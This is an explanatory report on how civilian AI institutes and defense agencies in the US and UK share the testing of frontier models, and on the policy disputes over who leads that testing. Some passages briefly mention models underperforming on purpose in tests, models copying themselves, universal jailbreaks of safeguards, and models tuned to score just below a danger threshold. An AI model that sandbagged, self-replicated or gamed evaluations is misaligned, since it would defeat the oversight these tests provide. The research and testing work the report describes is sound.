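# Cooperation between civilian AI safety institutes and defense test organizations

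## The organizations and the two kinds of testing

Since 2023, governments have tested commercial AI models for dangers to national security. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Private companies build these models and sell them to almost anyone, and the coding ability that makes a model useful to a bank can also help a criminal break into the bank's systems. Both civilian institutes and defense bodies examine the models. The civilian institutes, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have agreements with the developers and employ specialists in measuring what a model can do. Defense bodies have unpublished knowledge of weapons and cyber operations, and some have spent decades testing equipment before soldiers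 depend on it. When the two sides cooperate, they may share access to a model, the tests, the methods or the people who run them, and they have to agree on who interprets the results.

### The civilian institutes

CAISI was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created it after issuing an executive order on AI in October 2023, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The institute could not compel companies to hand over their models, so it depended on their consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after public release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

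Ten months later, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reformed the institute as CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. It stayed inside NIST and, according to NIST (2025), became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and that autumn CAISI officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new vocabulary has no legal effect on AI regulation without an act of Congress.

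CAISI's current remit combines security testing with trade and international rivalry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI also helps industry write voluntary standards, looks for back doors in adversaries' models, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. In April 2026, for example, NIST had CAISI evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters and run it).

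Commerce remains the parent department, though its control may be weakening. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account in The Information, a technology news site, of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with Commerce. The account relies on unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor Commerce had commented when Reuters published its article.

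Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The work its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), listed in *Our 2025 year in review* is still broad, though he called the result of the change "a clearer, more focused remit." By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and studied hacking, chemistry and biology, as well as whether models copy themselves or underperform on purpose during tests. It had also studied how well models persuade people, in an experiment with more than 76,000 participants. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the National Cyber Security Centre and "defence science agencies" work closely with it.

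### The defense bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the networks that carry military and intelligence secrets. It is part of the Defense Department, called the Department of War in recent official documents, and its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. As nominee for NSA director, Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd said in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* that the agency's AI Security Center detects and counters threats to AI systems in the department, in national security networks and among defense contractors.

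That work protects AI, which is different from measuring the harm an AI model could do. However, the law setting out the center's duties lets the director add functions, and since June 2026 Executive Order 14409 has made the director responsible for deciding which models' hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) supplies AI tools to the US military. The Pentagon formed it from several older offices in 2021 and 2022, according to DefenseScoop, and put it under the research and engineering chief in August 2025. It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office supports the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, and has written much of the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI.

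The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is responsible for judging whether weapons work in combat. The office oversees realistic trials, most of which the armed services' own test agencies carry out, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 the secretary ordered it to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed this reorganization in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

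Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Its scientists advise ministers and the armed forces on subjects from armor to cyber defense, and its site at Porton Down specializes in chemical and biological threats. Dstl has been a partner of UK AISI since 2025.

The NSA is a defense agency, but it does not test weapons. The best-documented American cooperation runs through it, both under the executive order and in the TRAINS Taskforce, where CAISI brings agencies together to test models. In the American debate, "defense testing" therefore usually refers to work by codebreakers and network defenders rather than weapons testers.

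### One model, two tests

Both civilian and defense organizations have a reason to test Google's Gemini, for example. Its maker, Google DeepMind, has a testing agreement with CAISI, and the Defense Department offers Gemini to all its personnel through a service called GenAI.mil, on networks approved for sensitive work.

A dangerous-capability evaluation treats Gemini as something a malicious stranger might get hold of. Take chemistry. Testers could recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and have specialists grade the synthesis plans that each group writes. The gap between the groups is the uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. If 20 percent of the search-engine group wrote a workable plan and 35 percent of the Gemini group did, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. (The figures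 are invented.)

Trials with people are slow, so testers also use sets of questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one called DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISI. It has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale put them to roughly 30 frontier models. Models generally got about half right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use. The accuracy scores concern knowledge and the second finding concerns safeguards, but neither directly measures uplift, because no novice took part in answering the questions. CAISI is still working out how to measure uplift well, and its draft guidance is open for public comment until February 2027.

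If a division's staff wanted Gemini to read several hundred reports each night and draft the commander's morning summary, military testers would ask whether the staff could rely on it for that job, with the people, equipment and opponents they would actually have. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides this work into four parts. Testers examine the model by itself, then the model inside the larger software system, then how well people can make decisions with it. The fourth part is the operational test, in which they watch it "performing representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries."

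The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction between developmental testing, which checks a system against its contract and performance requirements, and operational testing, which measures whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with it. For the morning summary, the contract might specify speed and accuracy on a fixed set of documents. The operational trial would use ordinary staff officers on a night shift, a slow connection and an opposing team that plants false reports. Testers would count the reports that Gemini missed or invented, watch whether the officers caught the errors, and ask the officers about fatigue and frustration. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), surveys are often the only way to evaluate such things.

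| | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Military test and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What harm could a malicious user do with the model? | Can this unit rely on it for this task? |
| Conditions | Weakened safeguards, skilled prompting, useful tools, repeated attempts | The version, network and operators that the forces will use, with a realistic opponent |
| Pass mark | None built in; a developer or government sets a danger threshold | Requirements for the task, fixed before the trial |
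| Customer | The developer, and officials responsible for public security | Commanders, buyers, the defense secretary and Congress |

A high score on the chemistry test is a warning, whereas a high score in the headquarters test is a reason to buy the system. For the major systems that DOT&E oversees, the standard is whether they are "operationally effective, suitable, survivable, and lethal," but a DualChem score does not lead to a comparable judgment. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

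Repeated trials also matter differently to the two kinds of testing. If Gemini completes a difficult step in a cyberattack on only 5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 percent. A 95 percent failure rate therefore gives little reassurance to an evaluator looking for danger. The headquarters has the opposite problem. If Gemini handles each report correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance that it handles 50 reports without a mistake is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are rough guides, but they show why one tester looks for the best performance a model can reach while the other worries about how often it falls short.

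### Access, safeguards and secrecy

Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets testers use a model before releasing it. The timing matters because the developer can still strengthen safeguards or delay the release, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In the United States the arrangement is voluntary. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners in May 2026, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A military tester usually gets access instead as part of the organization that is buying the model.

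Developers also often give CAISI reduced-safeguard versions, copies of a model with some or all of its refusals and filters removed. If Gemini declines to explain a synthesis, the tester learns that the refusal worked but not what the model could have explained. Refusals also fail. Beaumont reported that UK AISI, working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks," methods of getting around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. A test of the public version alone could therefore understate what a determined user would get. The headquarters, by contrast, needs to test the version its officers use, because they need to know how it behaves, including whether it refuses a legitimate question about chemical weapons during an attack.

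Secrecy complicates this cooperation. Governments classify information when its release would damage national security. The United States classifies it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and Britain as Official, Secret or Top Secret. To read secret material, a person needs a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a reason to see that particular material. Rudd called a robust clearance process the NSA's "first line of defense against insider threats."

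These rules can affect a model test at several points. The questions may be secret if they draw on what weapons designers know. The answers may also be secret, as may the conclusion that a certain model can defeat a certain defense. Testers then have to run the model on an approved network, since typing a secret into an ordinary commercial service would disclose it to people without clearances. The developer's engineers also need clearances to read a classified finding about the model they built. The May 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified environments, so CAISI can take part in classified work, although its remit puts it in the lead only for unclassified evaluations.

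### CAISI and the weapons testers

There is no known public record of CAISI working with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists only two Defense Department bodies, CDAO and the NSA, among the founding members of the taskforce, TRAINS. TRAINS had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, but NIST's announcement does not name those that joined later. CAISI's remit mentions coordination with the Defense Department in general. DOT&E's introduction to its latest annual report does not list CAISI among the partners it plans to work with on new technology, including AI. The partners it lists are the armed services, defense agencies, universities, national laboratories, research centers and industry.

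The services' test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, are also absent from the TRAINS founding list and from CAISI's remit. The evidence about these agencies is thinner, because each service keeps its own records and a local arrangement could easily go unnoticed.

The lack of a public record is now weaker evidence that something didn't happen, because the Pentagon publishes less than it used to. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that it had stopped issuing these reports by the end of August 2026. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived DOT&E's annual reports and oversight lists because, it says, the originals have become much harder to find. Vincent found that CDAO's redesigned website names only two of the office's leaders.

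CDAO is the most likely link between CAISI and the weapons testers, if one exists. It was a founding member of TRAINS, which also includes CAISI, and the web page where it published its testing frameworks linked to DOT&E. These are limited ties, and nobody has publicly documented a CAISI result informing an operational test, or the reverse.

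## The case for a civilian institute in the lead

From October 2024 until June 2026, official US policy was for a civilian institute to lead the testing of frontier models, with defense agencies and nuclear laboratories supplying what it lacked. President Biden set this policy, and President Trump kept it in his 2025 AI plan, although they disagreed about much else in AI policy. Executive Order 14409 later gave the NSA the decision on models' hacking ability, but many people still support a civilian lead.

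When NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said the institute would lead by bringing together the government's scattered experts on AI and national security. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI but kept it as the companies' main contact. Support in Congress is bipartisan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has drafted a broad AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also want to authorize it, according to Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

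Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements with CAISI. These agreements show that the companies are willing to work with CAISI, but they are weaker evidence than a stated preference for it over the NSA.

### What a civilian lead offers

Without a single contact point, a developer preparing a release could hear from several agencies at once. The NSA might ask to test the model's hacking ability, and an Energy Department laboratory its nuclear knowledge, each with its own contract and its own copy of the unreleased model. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) addressed this by making the institute the main contact between agencies and developers. The institute would arrange voluntary tests before and after release. If any agency then concluded that someone could use a model to do significant harm to public safety, the institute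 would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending a fix.

Supporters also cite NIST's experience with measurement and standards, which NIST put at more than 120 years when it announced the first agreements. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said in May 2026 that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. Consistent measurement lets officials compare results. Suppose one agency reports that a model solved 30 percent of its hacking exercises and another reports 60 percent. Unless both used the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same scoring, officials can't tell whether the second agency found a greater danger or just set easier exercises. However, AI testing is much younger than most of what NIST measures, and CAISI is still consulting on how to measure uplift.

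A civilian lead can also cover a wider range of risks. The memorandum assigned the NSA one subject to test, offensive cyber operations. It assigned the institute hacking, biology, chemical weapons and "system autonomy," meaning what a model can do without human direction. The institute was also to look at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. A test of hacking alone would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but could still help someone grow a dangerous pathogen.

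This argument has lost some force since 2024. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, lists the tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI. The list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risk and does not mention civil rights.

CAISI does not build weapons or break into foreign networks, so it has less reason to treat a dangerous ability as something to keep and use. Foreign governments may also be less suspicious of its tests. The memorandum addressed this problem in classified work on chemistry and biology by directing agencies to plan safeguards so that nobody would mistake an evaluation for "offensive capability development."

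In practice, a civilian lead only partly separates these missions. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, so the NSA may still examine the model of a developer that deals with CAISI. CAISI also has its own interests, since Lutnick asked it to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

### How the memorandum divided the work

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI came first, in August 2024. They provided for access to models and joint research on how to evaluate a model's abilities and reduce its risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. NIST did not mention a role for defense agencies when it announced the agreements.

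Two months later, the memorandum divided the work mainly by whether it was classified. The institute would lead unclassified tests, and other agencies would run classified ones in the fields they knew best. The exception was nuclear risk, where the Energy Department, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, would lead both kinds of work.

| Agency | Task under the October 2024 memorandum | Deadline |
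|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Test at least two frontier models before release for help with hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and for harmful autonomous behavior | April 2025 |
| NSA | Build the capacity for rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to build the capacity for classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risk, then evaluate a first model | February 2025 for the capacity, April 2025 for the evaluation |
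| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, consulting the Defense Department | Plan future classified tests of chemical and biological risk | May 2025 |

Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send the institute the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was supposed to report to the president at least once a year on the findings, whether developers' fixes had worked and whether the testing methods were good enough.

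The memorandum also limited the institute's role. Agencies could still test models they were considering buying, and the institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited national security work. In the earlier example, the institute could test whether Gemini would help a terrorist make a nerve agent, but the military would decide whether a headquarters could trust Gemini's morning summary. The memorandum did not direct the institute to help the weapons testers, which may explain why they and CAISI have so little visible contact.

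Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office in January 2025. By then he had rescinded the executive order that called for the memorandum, so the civilian lead depended on whether his administration wanted it.

### The taskforce and the Action Plan

The institute had started bringing the agencies together before Biden left office. In November 2024 it set up TRAINS, which it chaired. The founding members included the NSA, CDAO, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, Homeland Security's cyber defense agency, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST said members would contribute expertise and technical facilities, develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and assess national security risks together. They would also hold joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful results out of a model.

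The taskforce's fields included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities." The memorandum had not listed the last of these among the institute's testing subjects, and NIST did not define it. The phrase could cover testing whether a model helps an adversary design a drone or plan an artillery strike. That would still be a test for misuse, and it would reveal little about whether American troops could rely on the same model.

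Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* warned at the time that the institute's future was in doubt because Trump intended to repeal the order behind it. But the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the renamed center, CAISI, a long list of tasks, including leading evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. CAISI would work with agencies that know about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan did not repeat the memorandum's exception for nuclear risk. It also did not limit CAISI to unclassified tests, although Lutnick had put that limit in the center's instructions a month earlier and it remains there.

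Under the plan, CAISI would lead a second program with national security agencies to test models from rival countries. Testers would look for back doors and other malicious behavior, and compare the models' abilities with those of American models. CAISI would also convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to exchange evaluation methods.

Several of CAISI's tasks connected it more directly with defense. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would work with CAISI on understanding and controlling AI systems. The director of national intelligence would consult CAISI and the Defense Department on a standard for AI in the intelligence agencies. It would also help write security standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work. Its guidance on how federal agencies should test AI "for their distinct missions" could, in principle, bring civilian methods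 into military testing.

All of these were recommendations. A White House plan cannot appropriate money, and this one did not repeat the 30-day rule for sharing test results.

CAISI later rewrote its agreements with developers to match the plan and Lutnick's instructions. When it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were "ongoing" in updated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The agreements now had a wider purpose than in 2024, since according to NIST they also help the government compare American AI with that of other countries.

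Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had also begun working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. These methods could help when an agency will not reveal its test questions and a company will not hand over its model.

### One model, from access to feedback

Google DeepMind's agreement with CAISI allows CAISI to test a new version of Gemini before its release. Some of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 were of unreleased models. NIST did not say how much notice companies give or whether they wait for the results before releasing a model. It also did not list the models, so outsiders cannot check whether every major release was tested.

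Google would probably supply a copy of the model with reduced safeguards. NIST says developers "frequently" do this, which implies that CAISI sometimes tests models with their safeguards in place. CAISI would then run unclassified tests of hacking, biology and chemistry, which its remit covers.

Little information is available about tests involving the defense agencies. Under the White House memorandum, the NSA would use classified tests to measure how much Gemini could speed up a cyberattack. The Energy Department would have 30 days after receiving the model at the right classification level to complete an initial evaluation of its nuclear and radiological knowledge. The department's specialists would test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training to bring out more of its ability. The 2026 agreements allow classified testing and participation by other agencies'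 evaluators, but NIST's announcement does not include how often they take part or which models, if any, the NSA has tested through CAISI.

Somebody then has to combine the results. Under the memorandum, they would all have gone to the institute. In NIST's looser 2026 description, agency evaluators "regularly provide feedback" through TRAINS. Suppose CAISI rated Gemini's hacking ability as moderate and the NSA rated it as severe. The NSA's finding could still have gone to Google through the institute under the memorandum, but there was no procedure for deciding which agency was right.

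Finally, CAISI would tell Google what the testers had found and suggest changes. The memorandum called for this feedback before release, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. The announcement gives no example of a company changing a model because of a test. The arrangement is voluntary, so Google could decline the advice and release Gemini anyway.

### Results and legal standing

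TRAINS has grown since its founding, but its output is unclear. When NIST updated its announcement in May 2026, it did not name any benchmark, joint assessment or red-teaming exercise that the taskforce had completed. The figure of 40 evaluations is CAISI's total, and NIST did not say how many involved other agencies.

Secrecy may be part of the reason, since nobody would publish a good test of nuclear weapons knowledge. But the taskforce could report how many exercises it had held without revealing much. The public evidence shows that defense agencies were willing to join a group with a civilian chair, but not that the tests improved as a result.

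CAISI's legal position is a more serious weakness in the case for a civilian lead. The executive branch created the center, and Congress had not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's report on the Obernolte and Trahan draft. A commerce secretary could therefore rename it and rewrite its duties without a vote. Its leadership has also been unstable. Axios reported that Fall became director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job.

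Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, but an appropriation does not guarantee it a role. The NSA, by contrast, has an AI Security Center whose duties are set by law. When Trump gave the NSA director the decision on hacking ability in June 2026, no law gave CAISI a claim to that decision.

CAISI was able to do the work without a statute. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued after a change of president, and defense agencies kept taking part in TRAINS. But its lead role depended on White House support, and the White House later moved part of that role elsewhere.

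### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers have tried repeatedly to give CAISI a firmer basis. The House Science Committee passed a bill to authorize a similar body in 2024. In April 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, opened the *American Leadership in AI Act* with a section on CAISI.

Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have CAISI study and reduce national security risks under a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would also certify private organizations to audit the largest developers.

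Later that month, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a narrower Obernolte bill and postponed the dispute over funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the center in NIST under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director could arrange classified and unclassified evaluations with developers, covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That would give the center a legal basis for classified testing, which it does not lead under its current remit.

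The director would have to consult the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But unlike Biden's memorandum, the bill would not require the NSA to send its own results to the center.

The bill could also create conflicting definitions. The center would decide which abilities make a model a "covered frontier system," while the NSA director decides under Executive Order 14409 which models are "covered frontier models." The bill has no rule for reconciling the two if they differ. The bill would secure CAISI's existence, at least until the law expired after five years, but would not restore its lead role on hacking.

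The center would have no regulatory or enforcement power under this bill. If a developer gave the center information about an activity, governments could not use that information to regulate the activity, and the center could not publish it without consent. These limits support the argument for a single contact point, because a company has less to fear from showing its weaknesses to an organization that cannot punish it.

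The committee's vote did not quickly lead to a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

By December, lawmakers were proposing much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

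All three would give a civilian department more power over releases than CAISI has ever had. But putting the regulator in Commerce would not by itself determine who runs the classified tests. If the regulator had no cleared testers of its own, it would have to rely on the NSA's findings when deciding whether to block a model. Companies might also become less open with CAISI if its results could lead to a ban.

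The new powers would depend on how many models the government could examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about an earlier proposal for a pre-release check, arguing that the requirement would not have real force until CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

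## The case for the National Security Agency in the lead

The case for the NSA is mostly about hacking, and it became much stronger in April 2026. That month Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, called zero-days. Mythos found more than 10,000 of them across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should evaluate such models before release. In June, President Trump gave the NSA director the power to decide which models belong in this class.

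### Why the NSA

At a security conference in May 2026, Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described the NSA as the place "where our real computational brains are." He said "it would be insane not to" give the agency the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

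Because the NSA attacks and defends networks, its staff know which attacks work against a well-protected target. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a widely used router and writes a program to exploit it. A civilian tester can confirm in a laboratory that the program works. The NSA may also know whether a foreign intelligence service already uses the flaw, which military bases have the router, and whether monitoring at those bases would detect an intruder. Those facts help determine how much danger the model adds. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the agency as having one of the government's strongest cyber workforces.

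Much of the knowledge needed to test AI models for national security risks is classified, and the NSA already has the cleared staff and approved networks to run tests that use it. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold that would mark it as dangerous.

Another argument is timing. A model that finds thousands of software flaws helps whoever gets it first, because defenders can use it to repair software and attackers can use it to break in. Other developers have introduced models with similar abilities since April, so early access to one company's product would not be enough. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

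The agency can also offer developers help with security in return. On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their technology. According to Horizon, the center could help vet employees, stage joint exercises against a company's models and secure its data centers. It could also help stop distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A standards laboratory would struggle to provide all of that, and the memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department.

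But Himes and Kosiba were asking for access, not leadership. Himes thought Commerce should have a role too, and that people "across the government" should be looking at these abilities. The case for leadership also depends on the assumption that the agency that knows the most about attacks should decide how much hacking ability is too much. That decision is partly technical, but it also depends on how much delay to its AI industry the country will accept, and the agency has no special knowledge of that.

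The NSA's expertise is also limited to hacking. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment," according to Horizon, though many experts are skeptical. If he is right, the NSA would have a much weaker claim to lead the response.

### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

The dispute became public in May. On May 5, NIST announced CAISI's three new testing agreements. Within days, CAISI staff took the announcement off NIST's website without being told why, The Next Web reported. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large AI evaluation center under the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. One person described the struggle as a "knife fight" to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, who reported in The Washington Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that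 the administration was "sharply split" over a bigger role for those agencies.

Commerce officials predicted that companies would stop cooperating if testing moved to the intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as weaponized. The evidence on cooperation is mixed. Horizon noted that OpenAI publicly argued for a civilian evaluator. But Anthropic let the NSA use Mythos during its lawsuit against the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on military use. The objection about foreign reactions may hold up better. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers outside the United States could face security objections at home if they submitted models to an American signals intelligence agency.

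Some officials close to the AI industry wanted little testing by anyone. On May 21, Trump canceled the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. The draft would have authorized the NSA to run classified evaluations and let the government study new models for 90 days before public release, according to CyberScoop. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly persuaded him to cancel. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

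According to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the effort to revive the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played a minimal part, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, was more interested in getting early access for the Pentagon.

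Trump signed a revised order privately on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two changes. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the tests must consult, whereas the May draft had them consult the director of NIST directly. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, since Trump had signed "practically the same document." The order omitted the proposed center under the director of national intelligence.

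### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until August 1, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for frontier models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Defense Department would act through the NSA director, and Homeland Security through the head of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

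The order requires these departments to consult NIST, among other offices, on that work. It assigns the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" differently: "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA," who must consult several officials but not NIST. NIST, the country's measurement laboratory, can therefore advise on how to build the test but has no stated part in deciding what result counts as dangerous. The director is also not required to consult the Treasury, which helps lead the design.

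| Official | Designing the benchmark and framework | Deciding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Joint lead, for the defense secretary | Decides |
| CISA director | Joint lead, for the homeland security secretary | Consulted |
| Treasury secretary | Joint lead | Not named |
| National cyber director | Consulted, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
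| NIST director | Consulted, for the commerce secretary | Not named |

The phrase "such a determination" is slightly ambiguous. The sentence before it is about determining the threshold, so the director could in theory have the power only to set the threshold, not to decide whether each model meets it. Commentators generally assume the power covers both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting one official set the standard and apply it, and proposes outside assessors as a check.

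Developers can choose how far to take part. A company may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The company may also help the government choose "trusted partners," such as banks or utilities, that will receive the model early so they can strengthen their defenses.

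The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose Google planned to give a new version of Gemini to some banks on October 31 and to the public on December 1. The government could have it from October 1, two months before the public. If Google skipped the banks and released Gemini to everyone at once, the order would not make clear when the period began. The order also sets no minimum, so Google could give the government access for just three days.

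Nothing happens automatically when the access period ends, and section 3 does not let the testers extend it, demand a fix or stop the release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a license, but they can still use another law.

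Lutnick did so within two weeks, imposing export controls on Anthropic, which had to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually reach other companies. By the end of June, the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

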